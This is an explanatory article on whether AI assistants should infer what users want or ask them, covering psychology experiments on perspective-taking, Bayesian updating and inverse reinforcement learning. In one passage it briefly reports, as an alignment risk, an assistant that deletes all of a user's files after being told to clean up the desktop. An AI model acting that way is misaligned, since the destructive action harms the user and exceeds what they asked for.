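# Should AI systems infer what people want or ask them?

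## What is the difference between inferring what someone wants and asking?

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks people describe in ordinary language. Most assistants today run on a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from an enormous amount of writing, and many can also search the web, fill in forms and make payments. A person's description of a task almost never covers everything. The assistant can infer the rest from evidence it already has, or it can ask. Deciding when it should infer and when it should ask is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want. Psychologists and economists have long studied a human version of this problem, which is how one person can know what another wants.

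A user in Brussels who types "book me a trip to Lyon for Thursday" has specified a city and a day, but not whether to take a train or plane, whether a lower price makes up for a longer journey, whether they need a hotel, or whether they want a return trip. Even "for Thursday" could mean leaving on Thursday or being in Lyon by Thursday morning, which would require leaving on Wednesday.

A user's intent is what they want from a particular request, including the parts they leave unsaid. A request is underspecified if it fits several different intents. Nearly every request is underspecified in this sense, mostly without harm. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. The user hasn't specified the food or the wood of the table, and the table probably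 matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. Similarly, when a user asks an assistant to book a trip to Lyon, the seat number hardly matters, but the arrival time may be crucial if the user has a meeting at ten. The number of missing details is therefore a poor guide to how badly a request can go wrong.

### Four ways of filling the gap

The easiest way to infer what someone wants is to guess from the request and general knowledge. People who say "Thursday" usually mean the coming one, and people who travel usually want to come back. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, makes this the default for small matters. It says the models should assume that users want roughly what an "average, reasonable human being" wants, and skip trivial questions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls such defaults a "best guess"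 for cases where nobody has specified a preference. These guesses are based on what travellers in general want, and the user in Brussels may want something different.

The assistant can also infer from the person's past behaviour. If the user's account holds six earlier trips, five of them by rail, that is evidence about this user and not just about travellers. It is still evidence about other occasions. An employer may have paid for those five, or the user may have had a child along. (Inverse reinforcement learning, which a later section explains, turns this kind of inference into a mathematical method.)

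The assistant can instead ask a clarifying question before acting, such as "Would you rather take the train or fly?" The answer provides evidence about this trip from the person best placed to give it, but asking takes that person's time and attention.

Lastly, the assistant can act and accept a correction, meaning whatever the user says afterwards to change the result. For example, it puts together an itinerary, and the user replies "not that early". *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that face miscommunication and changing intents, includes instructions telling a shopping assistant that when it is confident, showing a product "tells you everything a question would", because a dissatisfied shopper will say what is wrong. According to the same instructions, a refused purchase uses up twice as much of the shopper's patience as a question does. Nguyen-Hien, Teh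 and colleagues (2026) write in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that earlier research on clarification generally assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant acts, which rules this option out. How attractive the option is depends on what the action does, since a user can quickly reject a proposed itinerary but not a non-refundable ticket.

An assistant that asks what someone wants still has to infer. To ask "train or plane?", it must already have guessed that the means of transport matters more than the seat. It must then interpret the reply. If the user writes "whichever is easier", that could mean fewer changes, less total time, or the station closer to home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes two ways to read a person's answer about what they prefer, either as one more piece of behaviour or as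 a report by someone with privileged access to their own mind. On either reading, someone has to infer what the person wants from what they said. Asking gives the assistant new evidence, which comes from the user, concerns this request, and arrives before the assistant has committed to anything.

Psychologists draw a similar line between two ways of understanding other people. In perspective-taking, someone predicts another person's mind by imagining themselves in that person's place, with no new information from them. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) contrast this with getting the other's perspective directly, for instance through conversation, which *Through a looking glass darkly* calls "perspective getting". Eyal and colleagues also describe egocentric projection, in which people who are short of time or attention fall back on their own view and assume that others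 share it. An assistant that books whatever the average traveller likes is in the perspective-taker's position, because it has received no new information from the person concerned. It is not quite projecting in this sense, though, since it has no travel habits of its own. Whether imagining or asking works better between people is a question for experiment, which the next section discusses.

### Preferences: stated, revealed and reflective

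A preference is what a person would choose or rate higher among given options. It is broader than an intent, which belongs to one request. A user may prefer trains to planes and still intend to fly on Thursday because the only train that fits their schedule leaves at five in the morning.

Asking people what they want gives their stated preferences, while inferring it from their choices gives their revealed preferences, and the two can differ. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions. It contrasts these with the person's actual interests and lists five conditions under which the two tend to diverge: the person passively accepted a default, the choice was complicated, the person had little experience with it, a third party's marketing shaped it, or its costs and benefits fell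 at different times. For example, if a booking site ticks the insurance box in advance, some customers will have a long record of buying insurance. An assistant that learns from this record will learn mostly about the effect of the default, rather than whether those customers want insurance.

Timing is the least obvious of the five. Beshears and colleagues illustrate it with a task that takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. Suppose someone counts anything that is not immediate at half its value. Well in advance, they weigh 2 units of effort against 3 of benefit and agree to do the task. When the time comes, the effort counts in full, so they weigh 4 against 3 and decline. Similarly, a traveller who books the six o'clock train and then stays in bed has revealed two conflicting preferences, and an assistant can't tell from behaviour alone which one it should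 serve on the next trip.

A reflective preference is the one a person would hold after thinking the matter through. The philosopher Richard Arneson's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires "thoroughgoing deliberation" with all pertinent information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning. The encyclopedia adds that there seems to be no easy way to work out any real person's reflective preferences. The term "informed preferences" has two meanings. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) uses it for what someone would want if they were rational and informed, which nobody can observe, while Beshears and colleagues use it for choices that trained or educated people actually make.

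*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that aligning a system with revealed preferences is not enough, since those preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful, or adapted to poor circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference of any kind is evidence about those things and should not itself be the target. If the user takes the train because they resolved to fly less, knowing that reason would help an assistant plan next month's trip to Lisbon, where there is no convenient train and past bookings would be of little help.

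An assistant may look for intentions that the user has not formed yet. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions are parts of larger plans and typically partial, with details that people fill in as they need them. The user in Brussels may not have thought about a hotel.

Training an assistant by trial and error takes far more conversations than volunteers can supply, so many researchers use a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to play a user. Pranav and colleagues start with a complete description of what the user wants, remove some of the details, and rewrite the rest as a natural request. The simulated user keeps the full description and answers only what the assistant asks. In the Lyon case, the full description would be "train, arrive before noon, under €150, one night near the station", and the assistant would see only the original sentence.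 Researchers can then measure exactly how much of the description the assistant has recovered. However, this method assumes that the user has a complete intent before the first question, which a real traveller may lack.

### Asking for information and asking for permission

An assistant can ask a user for information ("Which do you prefer, train or plane?") or for permission ("May I pay €140 now?"). It may know from long experience exactly which train the user will want and still have no authority to spend the money. If the user says "just book something", the assistant has that authority but knows no more than before about what the user prefers.

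OpenAI's Model Spec covers both inferring and asking under what it calls a scope of autonomy. This is an understanding between user and assistant about which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, how much time, money or data access it may use, and when it must pause for "clarification or approval". The document's example is a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists its plans: flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000, and everything reserved within 24 hours. It also states its assumption that the user prefers non-stop flights, invites corrections, and asks whether to go ahead.

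The line about non-stop flights is a guess the user can correct, while the line about the budget is a request for authority. Answering both with a single "yes" is efficient, but that "yes" is weak evidence about the flights, because a user who cares mainly about the total may never have read the line about them. OpenAI also warns against asking for confirmation of trivial actions, since users could get into the habit of approving everything. An approval given out of habit still authorises the payment, but it is almost no evidence of what the user wants.

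### Belief and evidence

An assistant can assign a probability to each possible intent behind a request instead of settling on one. When it gets new evidence, it updates these probabilities under Bayes' rule by multiplying each one by how likely the evidence would be if that intent were the true one, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the only thing left to settle about the trip to Lyon is whether the user wants to take the train or fly, and general knowledge makes the train somewhat more likely. The assistant then finds that the user flew on the last comparable trip. Later it asks whether anything about the journey is especially important, and the user replies, "I need to get some work done on the way". The figures are invented.

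| | Train | Plane |
|---|---|---|
| Belief from the request alone | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of the earlier flight, if this is the intent | 30% | 80% |
| Belief after seeing the earlier flight | 36% | 64% |
| Chance of the answer about work, if this is the intent | 80% | 20% |
| Belief after the answer | 69% | 31% |

In the third row, the train gets 60% × 30% = 18% and the plane gets 40% × 80% = 32%. Dividing each by their 50% total gives 36% for the train and 64% for the plane. The last row is calculated the same way. Past behaviour changed the assistant's best guess from train to plane, and one answer changed it back. Some uncertainty remained because some people work on planes, but a more direct question would have drawn a more decisive answer.

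Nguyen-Hien and colleagues write the rule in a form that covers any message from the user:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\cdot \pi^{\text{user}}(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, \theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a possible intent, $b_{t-1}$ and $b_t$ are the belief before and after the message, $a_t$ is what the user has just said or done, and $s_{t-1}$ is the situation up to that point. The factor $\pi^{\text{user}}$ is a model of the user and supplies the second and fourth rows of the table. The same update applies whether $a_t$ is an opening request, an answer or a correction. If the user model is wrong, the belief will be wrong too, and the calculation will not reveal the error.

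The table also leaves out some intents, such as getting a lift with a colleague. A missing intent has probability zero, and multiplying zero by any number still gives zero. Nobody can list every intent that a sentence might express, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have a language model propose a small set of hypotheses and score how well each fits the conversation. The model can add and drop hypotheses as messages come in, so it could add the lift with a colleague later.

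### Why the choice matters for alignment

Gabriel distinguishes a system that does what its user instructs from one that does what its user intends. He illustrates the risk of the first with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Similarly, a coach that arrives in Lyon at ten to midnight on Thursday satisfies every word of the request. A system that follows the user's intention avoids this problem, provided it has the intention right. OpenAI lists misunderstanding among the ways a model might end up with misaligned goals, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

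An assistant can fail like that even when it is obedient and skilled. Greater ability can make the failure worse, because a more capable assistant will also book the hotel for the wrong night and move the user's Friday meetings to match. OpenAI argues in its 2026 account that ambiguity does more harm as models grow more capable and act more on their own.

An assistant should not always ask. Gabriel points out that people may be unable to continuously direct systems that work far faster than they do, so such systems need to make sound decisions by default. He also notes that a clearly expressed intention can be misinformed or harmful, and asking someone what they intend does not correct that. OpenAI's rule for unclear requests is a compromise between inferring and asking. The assistant should give an answer that holds up under different readings, or make a safe guess, while stating its assumptions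 and asking questions "as appropriate". When it acts in the world, it should limit the expected harm from irreversible mistakes. For the trip to Lyon, this favours holding a refundable seat over buying a non-refundable one. The rule does not specify how much doubt makes a question appropriate. Calculating the value of information, which is the expected gain from having the answer before acting, is meant to determine this.

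## Do people predict others' preferences better by imagining or by asking?

People predict what someone else wants more accurately when they ask. Most people expect imagining themselves in the other person's place to help too, but experiments have found little sign that it does. The most thorough evidence comes from 25 experiments that Eyal and colleagues ran with strangers and couples. All the participants were people, and a later section covers whether a language model's guess resembles perspective-taking.

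### Imagining the other person's point of view

Eyal and colleagues first surveyed what people expect. They gave each of 336 online workers a description of one of eight tests, such as judging an emotion from a photograph of a face or guessing which films a romantic partner would like. Each worker then predicted whether people told to put themselves in the other person's shoes would score higher than people given no special instructions. About 68% thought the instruction would help, 16% thought it would do harm, and 16% thought it would make no difference.

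Earlier studies had established that people told to imagine another person's perspective deliberate longer, feel more similar to that person and are less likely to assume that the person shares their views. But assuming less agreement makes predictions worse when the two people do agree. Eyal and colleagues point out that researchers often chose pairs they already knew disagreed, such as buyers and sellers, or Republicans and Democrats. With those pairs, anyone who relies less on their own opinion will score better, even if they have learnt nothing about the other side. A fair test has to compare predictions with what the other person really thinks, on questions where the two may or may not agree.

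In the first 15 experiments, participants judged from pictures and videos of strangers which emotion a face or posture expressed, whether a smile was fake, or whether a speaker was lying. Participants told to take the other person's perspective took longer and reported trying harder to do so, so they were evidently following the instruction. Overall, they scored 0.26 standard deviations lower than the control group, which had no instruction. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and a difference of 0.2 or so counts as small.) The effect was inconsistent. In the fake-smile test, the instruction lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the next.

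The instruction did reduce projection, although it did not make participants better at reading faces. In a separate task, participants read about a girl who puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister then moves it to a red one. Compared with other participants, those who took the girl's perspective thought she was less likely to look in the red container, where they knew the violin was.

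A stranger's photograph gives a perspective-taker little information, so Experiments 16 to 24 used pairs who knew something about each other. Some were romantic partners, and others were strangers who had just had a short introductory conversation. They predicted each other's ratings of activities, films, jokes, videos, works of art and opinion statements, except in Experiment 24, where business students role-played a performance review and predicted each other's impressions. Several of these tasks should have favoured perspective-taking. For example, the jokes targeted either men or women, and nearly all the pairs who rated them were a man and a woman, so it was risky to assume that the other person shared one's own taste.

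The researchers measured accuracy in three ways: the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, the correlation between them, and the number of exact matches. These can come apart. Someone who guesses one point too high on every item has a perfect correlation and no exact matches at all. Eyal and colleagues pooled the results across experiments:

| Measure of accuracy | Effect of perspective-taking, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
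|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.16 worse | 0.03 worse to 0.30 worse |
| Correlation | 0.10 worse | 0.25 worse to 0.05 better |
| Exact matches | 0.01 worse | 0.23 worse to 0.20 better |

The confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that are plausible given the data. Accuracy fell on the distance measure, and the other two measures showed no clear effect. But the pooled figures combine couples with near-strangers. When Eyal and colleagues analysed romantic partners separately, accuracy on the distance measure again fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but the interval ran from 0.17 better to 0.48 worse. A modest benefit therefore remains possible for people who know each other well.

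Experiment 22 provides the strongest evidence for perspective-taking. Partners predicted each other's answers to 21 opinion statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". Those who imagined themselves as their partner predicted an average of 6.00 answers exactly, compared with 4.89 in the control group. But their predictions were off by almost as much on average (1.52 points against 1.56 on a seven-point scale). When Eyal and colleagues gave the same task to new couples in Experiment 23, perspective-takers predicted fewer answers exactly than the control group (4.03 against 4.64). With this many experiments and three ways of scoring them, one favourable result is unsurprising even if perspective-taking has no effect on accuracy.

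In some of the experiments with strangers, the researchers also tried other instructions, such as to think especially hard, copy the other person's facial expression, or rely on intuition. None improved accuracy, and the instruction to rely on intuition reduced it.

People in the control groups were also trying to work out what someone else thought, because the task required it. The experiments therefore can't rule out that perspective-taking helps someone who would otherwise not have considered the other person at all. Eyal and colleagues give the example of a politician proposing a policy, who might be more likely to use what they already know about citizens' views if told to take the citizens' perspective. However, the instruction could not make that knowledge more accurate.

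### Asking instead of imagining

In Experiment 25, Eyal and colleagues recruited 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner in each couple predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale, from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The researchers let some of the predictors ask their partners questions.

The researchers randomly assigned the predictors to five groups. The control group could use any strategy. The perspective-taking group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The other three groups spent five minutes asking their partners about the statements. One of these groups had the full list, one had only the even-numbered statements, and one had only the odd-numbered ones. The partners then went to separate rooms, where one rated the statements and the other predicted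 those ratings.

| Group | Exact hits out of 20 | Average distance (points) | Hits they believed they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 4.90 | 1.46 | 12.60 |
| Perspective-taking | 3.95 | 1.71 | 13.48 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | 7.43 | 1.15 | 14.45 |
| Asked about odd-numbered statements | 6.35 | 1.21 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all statements | 8.60 | 0.88 | 14.80 |

Someone choosing numbers at random would get about 2.9 hits, so ten years of living together gave the control group about two extra. Five minutes of asking about everything added nearly four more.

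The predictors who did better by asking had asked about the same statements they were then tested on. Eyal and colleagues themselves compare them to students who ask their teacher for the answers before an exam. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a conversation gives someone a general understanding of their partner. Groups that discussed half of the statements did as well on that half as the group that asked about everything, but no better than the control group on the other half.

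The exact hits in the table fit that account. The group that asked about everything got 43% right and the control group about 25%. Someone who scored 43% on ten statements and 25% on the other ten would get about 6.8 hits, and the two half-list groups averaged 6.9.

This result depends on the choice of statements, which came from a questionnaire whose items were meant to be unrelated. Knowing that someone has old-fashioned tastes does little to help predict whether they want to live in Paris. But many real preferences are related. If a traveller says they need to work on the way to Lyon, that helps predict whether they would prefer the train or the plane, whether they would accept a tight connection, and probably which seat they would want. Eyal and colleagues acknowledge that their results would have been different with closely related items. The experiment shows that asking about a preference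 helps people predict that preference. How much the answer helps them predict other preferences depends on how strongly the preferences are connected.

People who had just heard the answers still missed more than half of them, partly because the measure was strict. Partners gave their views in words, and the predictor had to turn something like "yes, mostly" into a number. They had about fifteen seconds per statement if they got through the whole list. Their average error was less than one point, so most of the misses must have been small. But interpreting an answer is itself a source of error, and an assistant faces the same difficulty when a user replies "whichever is easier".

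Each group had only about 21 couples. This matters little for the comparison between asking about everything and the control group, because they differed by 1.5 standard deviations in exact hits. The apparent harm from perspective-taking is less certain, because it was statistically significant for average distance but not for correlation or exact hits. The experiment also used each partner's own rating as the truth, so it can't detect cases where people misreport or don't know what they want, which a later section covers.

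The last column of the table may matter most for deciding when to ask. Across all five groups, predictors believed they had about 13.7 statements exactly right, but the true average was 6.2. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the control group, who had guessed, averaged 7.3, and the group that had asked about everything averaged 7.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If an assistant's confidence behaved the same way, it would not help the assistant decide when to ask.

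### When one's own view is a good guide

Imagining another person's perspective can fail because assuming that they share your preferences is sometimes accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by the consumer researcher Stephen Hoch, in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had assumed that they agreed about everything.

A simplified example shows how imagining another person's view can make predictions worse. Suppose two spouses agree on eight out of ten yes-or-no questions, and one tries to predict the other's answers. If they give their own answer every time, they get eight right. Each time they switch to the opposite answer, they gain a point if the two disagree on that question and lose one if they agree. Switching therefore helps only if they disagree on more than half of the questions where the predictor switches. Someone who vividly imagines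 how different their partner is, and switches on four questions at random, will on average get fewer right than someone who always gives their own answer.

The control-group couples in Experiment 25, however, would have predicted less accurately if they had copied their own answers. Their opinions differed by 1.77 points on average, while their predictions were off by only 1.46. In most of Experiments 16 to 23, Eyal and colleagues also told one group to assume that the other person thought as they did. These participants projected much more, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from the control group's. Hoch's result can therefore occur between very similar people, but it does not hold for couples in general.

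In *Inferring Perspective Versus Getting Perspective*, Zhou, Majka and Epley (2017) studied a situation in which projection works very well. They showed volunteers 50 emotional pictures and had them rate how each one made them feel. Other participants predicted those ratings from a video of the volunteer's face, the picture, or both. Those who saw the picture were far more accurate than those who saw only the face. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Understanding Other People Requires 'Being' Them, Not Reading Them* (2017), seeing the face as well as the picture did not improve accuracy.

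Participants expected the face to be much more informative than it was. As in Experiment 25, they misjudged which method had worked, and Zhou and colleagues found that people kept making this mistake even after trying both methods. The researchers attribute it to people overestimating both how much faces reveal and how much people differ in their reactions to the same thing.

Zhou and colleagues call this "getting perspective", although nobody asked anyone a question. The predictor gained new information about the other person's situation and then used their own reaction as a guide. This works for pictures because most people dislike the same unpleasant ones. It would work less well for a choice between a cheap slow train and an expensive fast one, because two people looking at the same timetable may want different things. Still, it shows that a predictor can get useful evidence without asking.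 For example, an assistant can learn something about a user's situation from their calendar and the timetable without interrupting them.

Projection is least accurate between people whose circumstances differ. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in the United States and Britain whether an AI program or a public servant should decide claims for welfare benefits. In most questions, the program was faster but wrongly rejected more claims, for instance one week faster with 5% more false rejections. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the program). Some gave their own view, while others predicted how the other group would answer, with non-claimants answering as claimants and claimants as non-claimants.

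In the American sample of 987 people, non-claimants were on average 5.9 points more willing than claimants to let the program decide. When non-claimants predicted claimants' answers, they guessed 6.4 points too high, so their predictions were close to their own answers. Claimants were not much better at predicting non-claimants' answers, guessing 4.8 points too low, though that estimate is imprecise because the sample included few claimants.

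For the British study, Dong and colleagues recruited 1,462 people, about half of them recipients of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. They also paid participants a small bonus for each prediction within five points of the other group's average. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were now off by only 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, when the real gap between the groups was 5.7, so they had allowed for only about a quarter of the difference. Their predictions were not detectably different if they knew a claimant, had claimed benefits in the past, or expected to in future.

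These errors are small on a 100-point scale, but they all point the same way, so averaging over more non-claimants would not remove them. Claimants made up only a fifth of the American sample, which was representative of the population by age, gender and ethnicity. A government that tuned its program to average opinion would mostly be following people who would never have to use it and who would be mistaken about those who do. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025), the published version with 3,249 participants, reports the same asymmetry. A possible explanation, which Dong and colleagues take from sociology, is that members of disadvantaged groups have more reason and opportunity to learn how the majority thinks than the majority has to learn how they think.

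Participants in the welfare study couldn't ask the other group questions, so the study doesn't measure how much a conversation would have helped. But the researchers learnt what claimants wanted by asking them, and non-claimants couldn't predict those answers by imagining, even when offered money to get them right.

### Later experiments on asking

*The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (Damen, Pollmann and Grassow, 2021) reports three experiments on whether people ask without being told to, and whether asking helps. The third, a partial replication of Eyal and colleagues' Experiment 25, involved 160 pairs of friends on video calls and 21 opinion statements, again rated on a seven-point scale. Predictors who had to ask about the statements were off by 0.86 points on average, and those who could not ask were off by 1.35. Eyal and colleagues' couples were off by 0.88 and 1.46,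 so asking had a similar benefit with different people, in a different country and over video.

Two more groups of friends had five minutes alone together and could choose whether to ask. Their errors fell in between, at 1.05 and 1.16 points. Within these groups, people who asked about more statements were considerably more accurate. Damen and colleagues did not include a perspective-taking group, so their experiment repeats only half of the original comparison. The evidence that imagining doesn't help still comes mainly from Eyal and colleagues.

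In the second experiment, 196 participants guessed what "Kim", supposedly a fellow student, thought ten products cost. Kim's replies were scripted from a real person's answers. Participants who could chat with Kim were allowed to ask what Kim thought of a product, but not for the price. Those with no chat were off by about 37 euros on average. Those who could choose whether to chat were off by 29, a clear improvement, while those who had to chat about every product were off by 32, which was not significantly better than no chat. Damen and colleagues suspect that having to ask about every product felt artificial. The questions were probably also not very informative, since hearing that someone finds a lamp well made leaves a good deal of doubt about the price they have in mind.

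Asking did not help in the first experiment, where participants predicted how happy another person would be with various ways of dividing money between the two of them. The 12 who asked something were off by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and the 34 who asked nothing were off by 0.77. The difference means little with so few people, and those who chose to ask may have found the task harder. Predictions were also compared with the average of 26 people's ratings rather than one person's. As with Zhou and colleagues' pictures, participants could predict well from their own feelings, because most people feel similarly about getting seven euros rather than three. This left little room for asking to improve their predictions.

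### Why people ask so little

Only 26% of participants in the first of these experiments asked the other person anything, although a chat window filled half the screen. In the second, 23% of those who had the option asked about every product, and 38% asked about one product or none. Among the friends, 70% asked about at least one of the 21 statements, but only 12.5% asked about all of them, and the average was fewer than nine. They had nothing else to do for those five minutes, and they knew exactly which statements were coming.

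Overconfidence seems to explain only a small part of why some people ask fewer questions than others, even though the couples in Experiment 25 overestimated how many answers they had right. Before the friends talked, Damen and colleagues asked the predictors how many statements they expected to get right. Those who expected to do well asked fewer questions, although their expectations were unrelated to their actual accuracy. The correlation between expected score and questions asked was −0.22, which would explain about 5% of the variation in how much people asked, and the confidence interval came very close to zero.

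People don't seem to avoid asking just because they fail to notice that the other person's view could differ from theirs. In the price experiment, Damen and colleagues gave half of the participants the real price of each product and reminded them each time that Kim did not know it. These participants had good reason to think that Kim's guess would differ from their own, but they asked no more than the others.

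Another possibility is that people don't realise asking works. The researchers described four ways of predicting someone's preference to the friends who had a choice: go by your own preference, go by what similar people like, go by the circumstances, or ask. They told half of these pairs that, according to research, asking is the most effective. Those pairs asked about 10.3 statements on average, and the others asked about 7.2. The difference was not statistically significant, and Damen and colleagues conclude that the advice did not work. But the experiment may have been too small to tell, because its results are compatible with anything from no effect to about six extra questions. Even after hearing that asking is the most effective strategy, people left half of the statements undiscussed.

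Recordings of the conversations suggest other reasons why predictors didn't ask more. One remarked that asking all the questions would be easiest, but "a little bit stupid". Another began to ask a friend about working from home but broke off, saying "I don't want to know it". Several read the statements aloud and answered them on their friend's behalf, and one friend objected, "Hey, I have to answer that." Many participants seem to have treated the task as a test of how well they knew each other, and asking as cheating. Damen and colleagues accept that their set-up may have encouraged this, and that people might ask more if something important depended on the answer.

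Even outside games, when another person's account is plainly important, people don't always ask for it or hear it out. Damen and colleagues cite research on medical consultations in which some doctors never invited patients to explain their concerns, and others interrupted them after an average of 23 seconds.

People tend to prefer guessing to asking when they choose presents. The best-known study on the subject is Gino and Flynn (2011), *Give them what they want*, which reported that recipients were more grateful for presents they had requested, while givers expected unrequested presents to be equally welcome. It would be unwise to rely on these findings without an independent replication. In 2023 Data Colada, a blog run by three behavioural scientists, published evidence of fraud in four other papers that Francesca Gino had co-authored. Gino denies wrongdoing. Many Co-Authors, a project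 that asked Gino's collaborators where the data for their joint papers came from, lists Gino as involved in collecting the data for all five studies in the gift paper.

*Overly Specific Gift Giving* (Steffel, Williams and LeBoeuf, 2015) reports a similar mismatch. In one study, 294 students chose between a gift card that works in any shop and one for the recipient's favourite clothes shop. Of those who imagined giving the card to a close friend, 65% chose the favourite shop, compared with 26% of those who imagined receiving it. In another of the paper's nine studies, the gift was for someone who loves frozen margaritas, and recipients had a stronger preference than givers for a good blender over a dedicated margarita machine. The choices in these two studies were hypothetical and nobody could ask, so they show how guesses go wrong but not what asking would achieve.

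Steffel and colleagues attribute the mismatch to what givers pay attention to. Givers think about the recipient's traits, such as being a keen shopper or a margarita drinker, whereas recipients think about their current needs, which change. Having givers first consider what they themselves would like to receive did not help, but directing their attention to what the recipient would like, rather than to the recipient's traits, did. An assistant that relies on a profile of its user could make the same mistake, for example by booking a window seat for someone who always takes one but has hurt a knee and needs the aisle.

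Givers also want to show that they know the recipient, and a present the recipient asked for can't show that. Consistent with this, Steffel and colleagues also found that people favoured overly specific presents more when choosing for someone close to them. The same wish may explain why some of the friends in Damen and colleagues' recordings were so reluctant to ask. Between people, a good guess can be valuable as a sign of attention, whether or not it gets the other person what they want.

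## How can a machine infer what someone wants from behaviour?

A machine can infer what someone wants by searching for preferences that would make their past choices sensible. It must assume something about how people turn preferences into choices, and even if that assumption is good, several different preferences usually fit the same choices. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which uses a person's behaviour to estimate their reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it.

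Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes its name from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes the reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks nobody can write the function down. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose programmer would have to list everything that matters on a road and specify exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. IRL instead starts with recordings of people driving and infers the weights that would explain how they drove.

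Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an engineer who only wants to copy someone's driving doesn't need the inferred weights to match what the driver really cares about. But an assistant that has to book a kind of trip its user has never taken needs to know their real preferences, because it has no earlier behaviour to copy.

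### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its first formal statement. They describe the world as a set of situations with several possible actions in each, and a person's behaviour as a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation. They also assume that the person always acts optimally. If $a_1$ stands for whatever the person does, a list of rewards $R$ explains the behaviour when, for every alternative action $a$,

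$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

Here $P_a$ contains the probabilities of moving between situations after action $a$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the total reward the person can expect from each situation onwards if they keep taking action $a_1$. The condition therefore means that switching to another action for one step never increases this expected total.

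A reward function that is zero everywhere always meets this condition, because it makes the left-hand side zero. Someone who wants nothing has no reason to act differently, so any behaviour is consistent with wanting nothing.

Many less trivial reward functions also meet the condition. To choose among them, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that are small and mostly zero, and under which the observed action beats the next best by a wide margin. These rules of thumb are reasonable, but they come from the researchers and not from the behaviour.

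Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, doesn't change which action is best. Ambiguity becomes a problem when two reward functions favour the same action in every situation the machine has observed but different actions in the next one.

### Allowing for mistakes

Real people don't always choose what suits them best, so most IRL methods now allow for some noise. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common models of choice: perfect optimality and two noisy versions of it. In one of the noisy models, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × value):

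$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}}$$

$V(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the more valuable option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose one option is worth 2 and the other 0. With β = 1, $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, so the person picks the better option with probability 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.881. With β = 0.5 the probability falls to 0.731, and with β = 2 it rises to 0.982. The probability depends only on β times the difference in value, so someone who cares twice as much but has half the β behaves the same way.

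In this model, mistakes help show how strong a preference is. If a person picks the option they like less 12% of the time, a machine can infer roughly how strongly they prefer the other one. If they never err, it can infer only which option they prefer. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) excludes perfectly consistent demonstrators for this reason.

### Three cheap train journeys and an expensive one

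Suppose an assistant is considering two explanations of a traveller's bookings. Under "wants cheap", the cheaper option has a value of 2 and the more expensive one 0. Under "dislikes flying", the train has a value of 2 and the plane 0. The assistant starts by giving each explanation a 50% probability, assumes β is 1, and updates by Bayes' rule as in the Lyon example.

| Trips | Cheaper option | Traveller takes | Chance if "wants cheap" | Chance if "dislikes flying" | Belief in "dislikes flying" afterwards |
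|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Train | Train | 0.881 each time | 0.881 each time | 50% |
| 4 | Plane | Train | 0.119 | 0.881 | 88.1% |

The assistant cannot determine from the first three trips which explanation is right, and three hundred more like them wouldn't change that. Ng and Russell's preference for a wide margin doesn't help either, since the margin is 2 in both cases. As long as the train stays cheaper, both explanations lead to the same booking, so the assistant could serve the traveller well for years and still have no basis for choosing when the plane first costs less.

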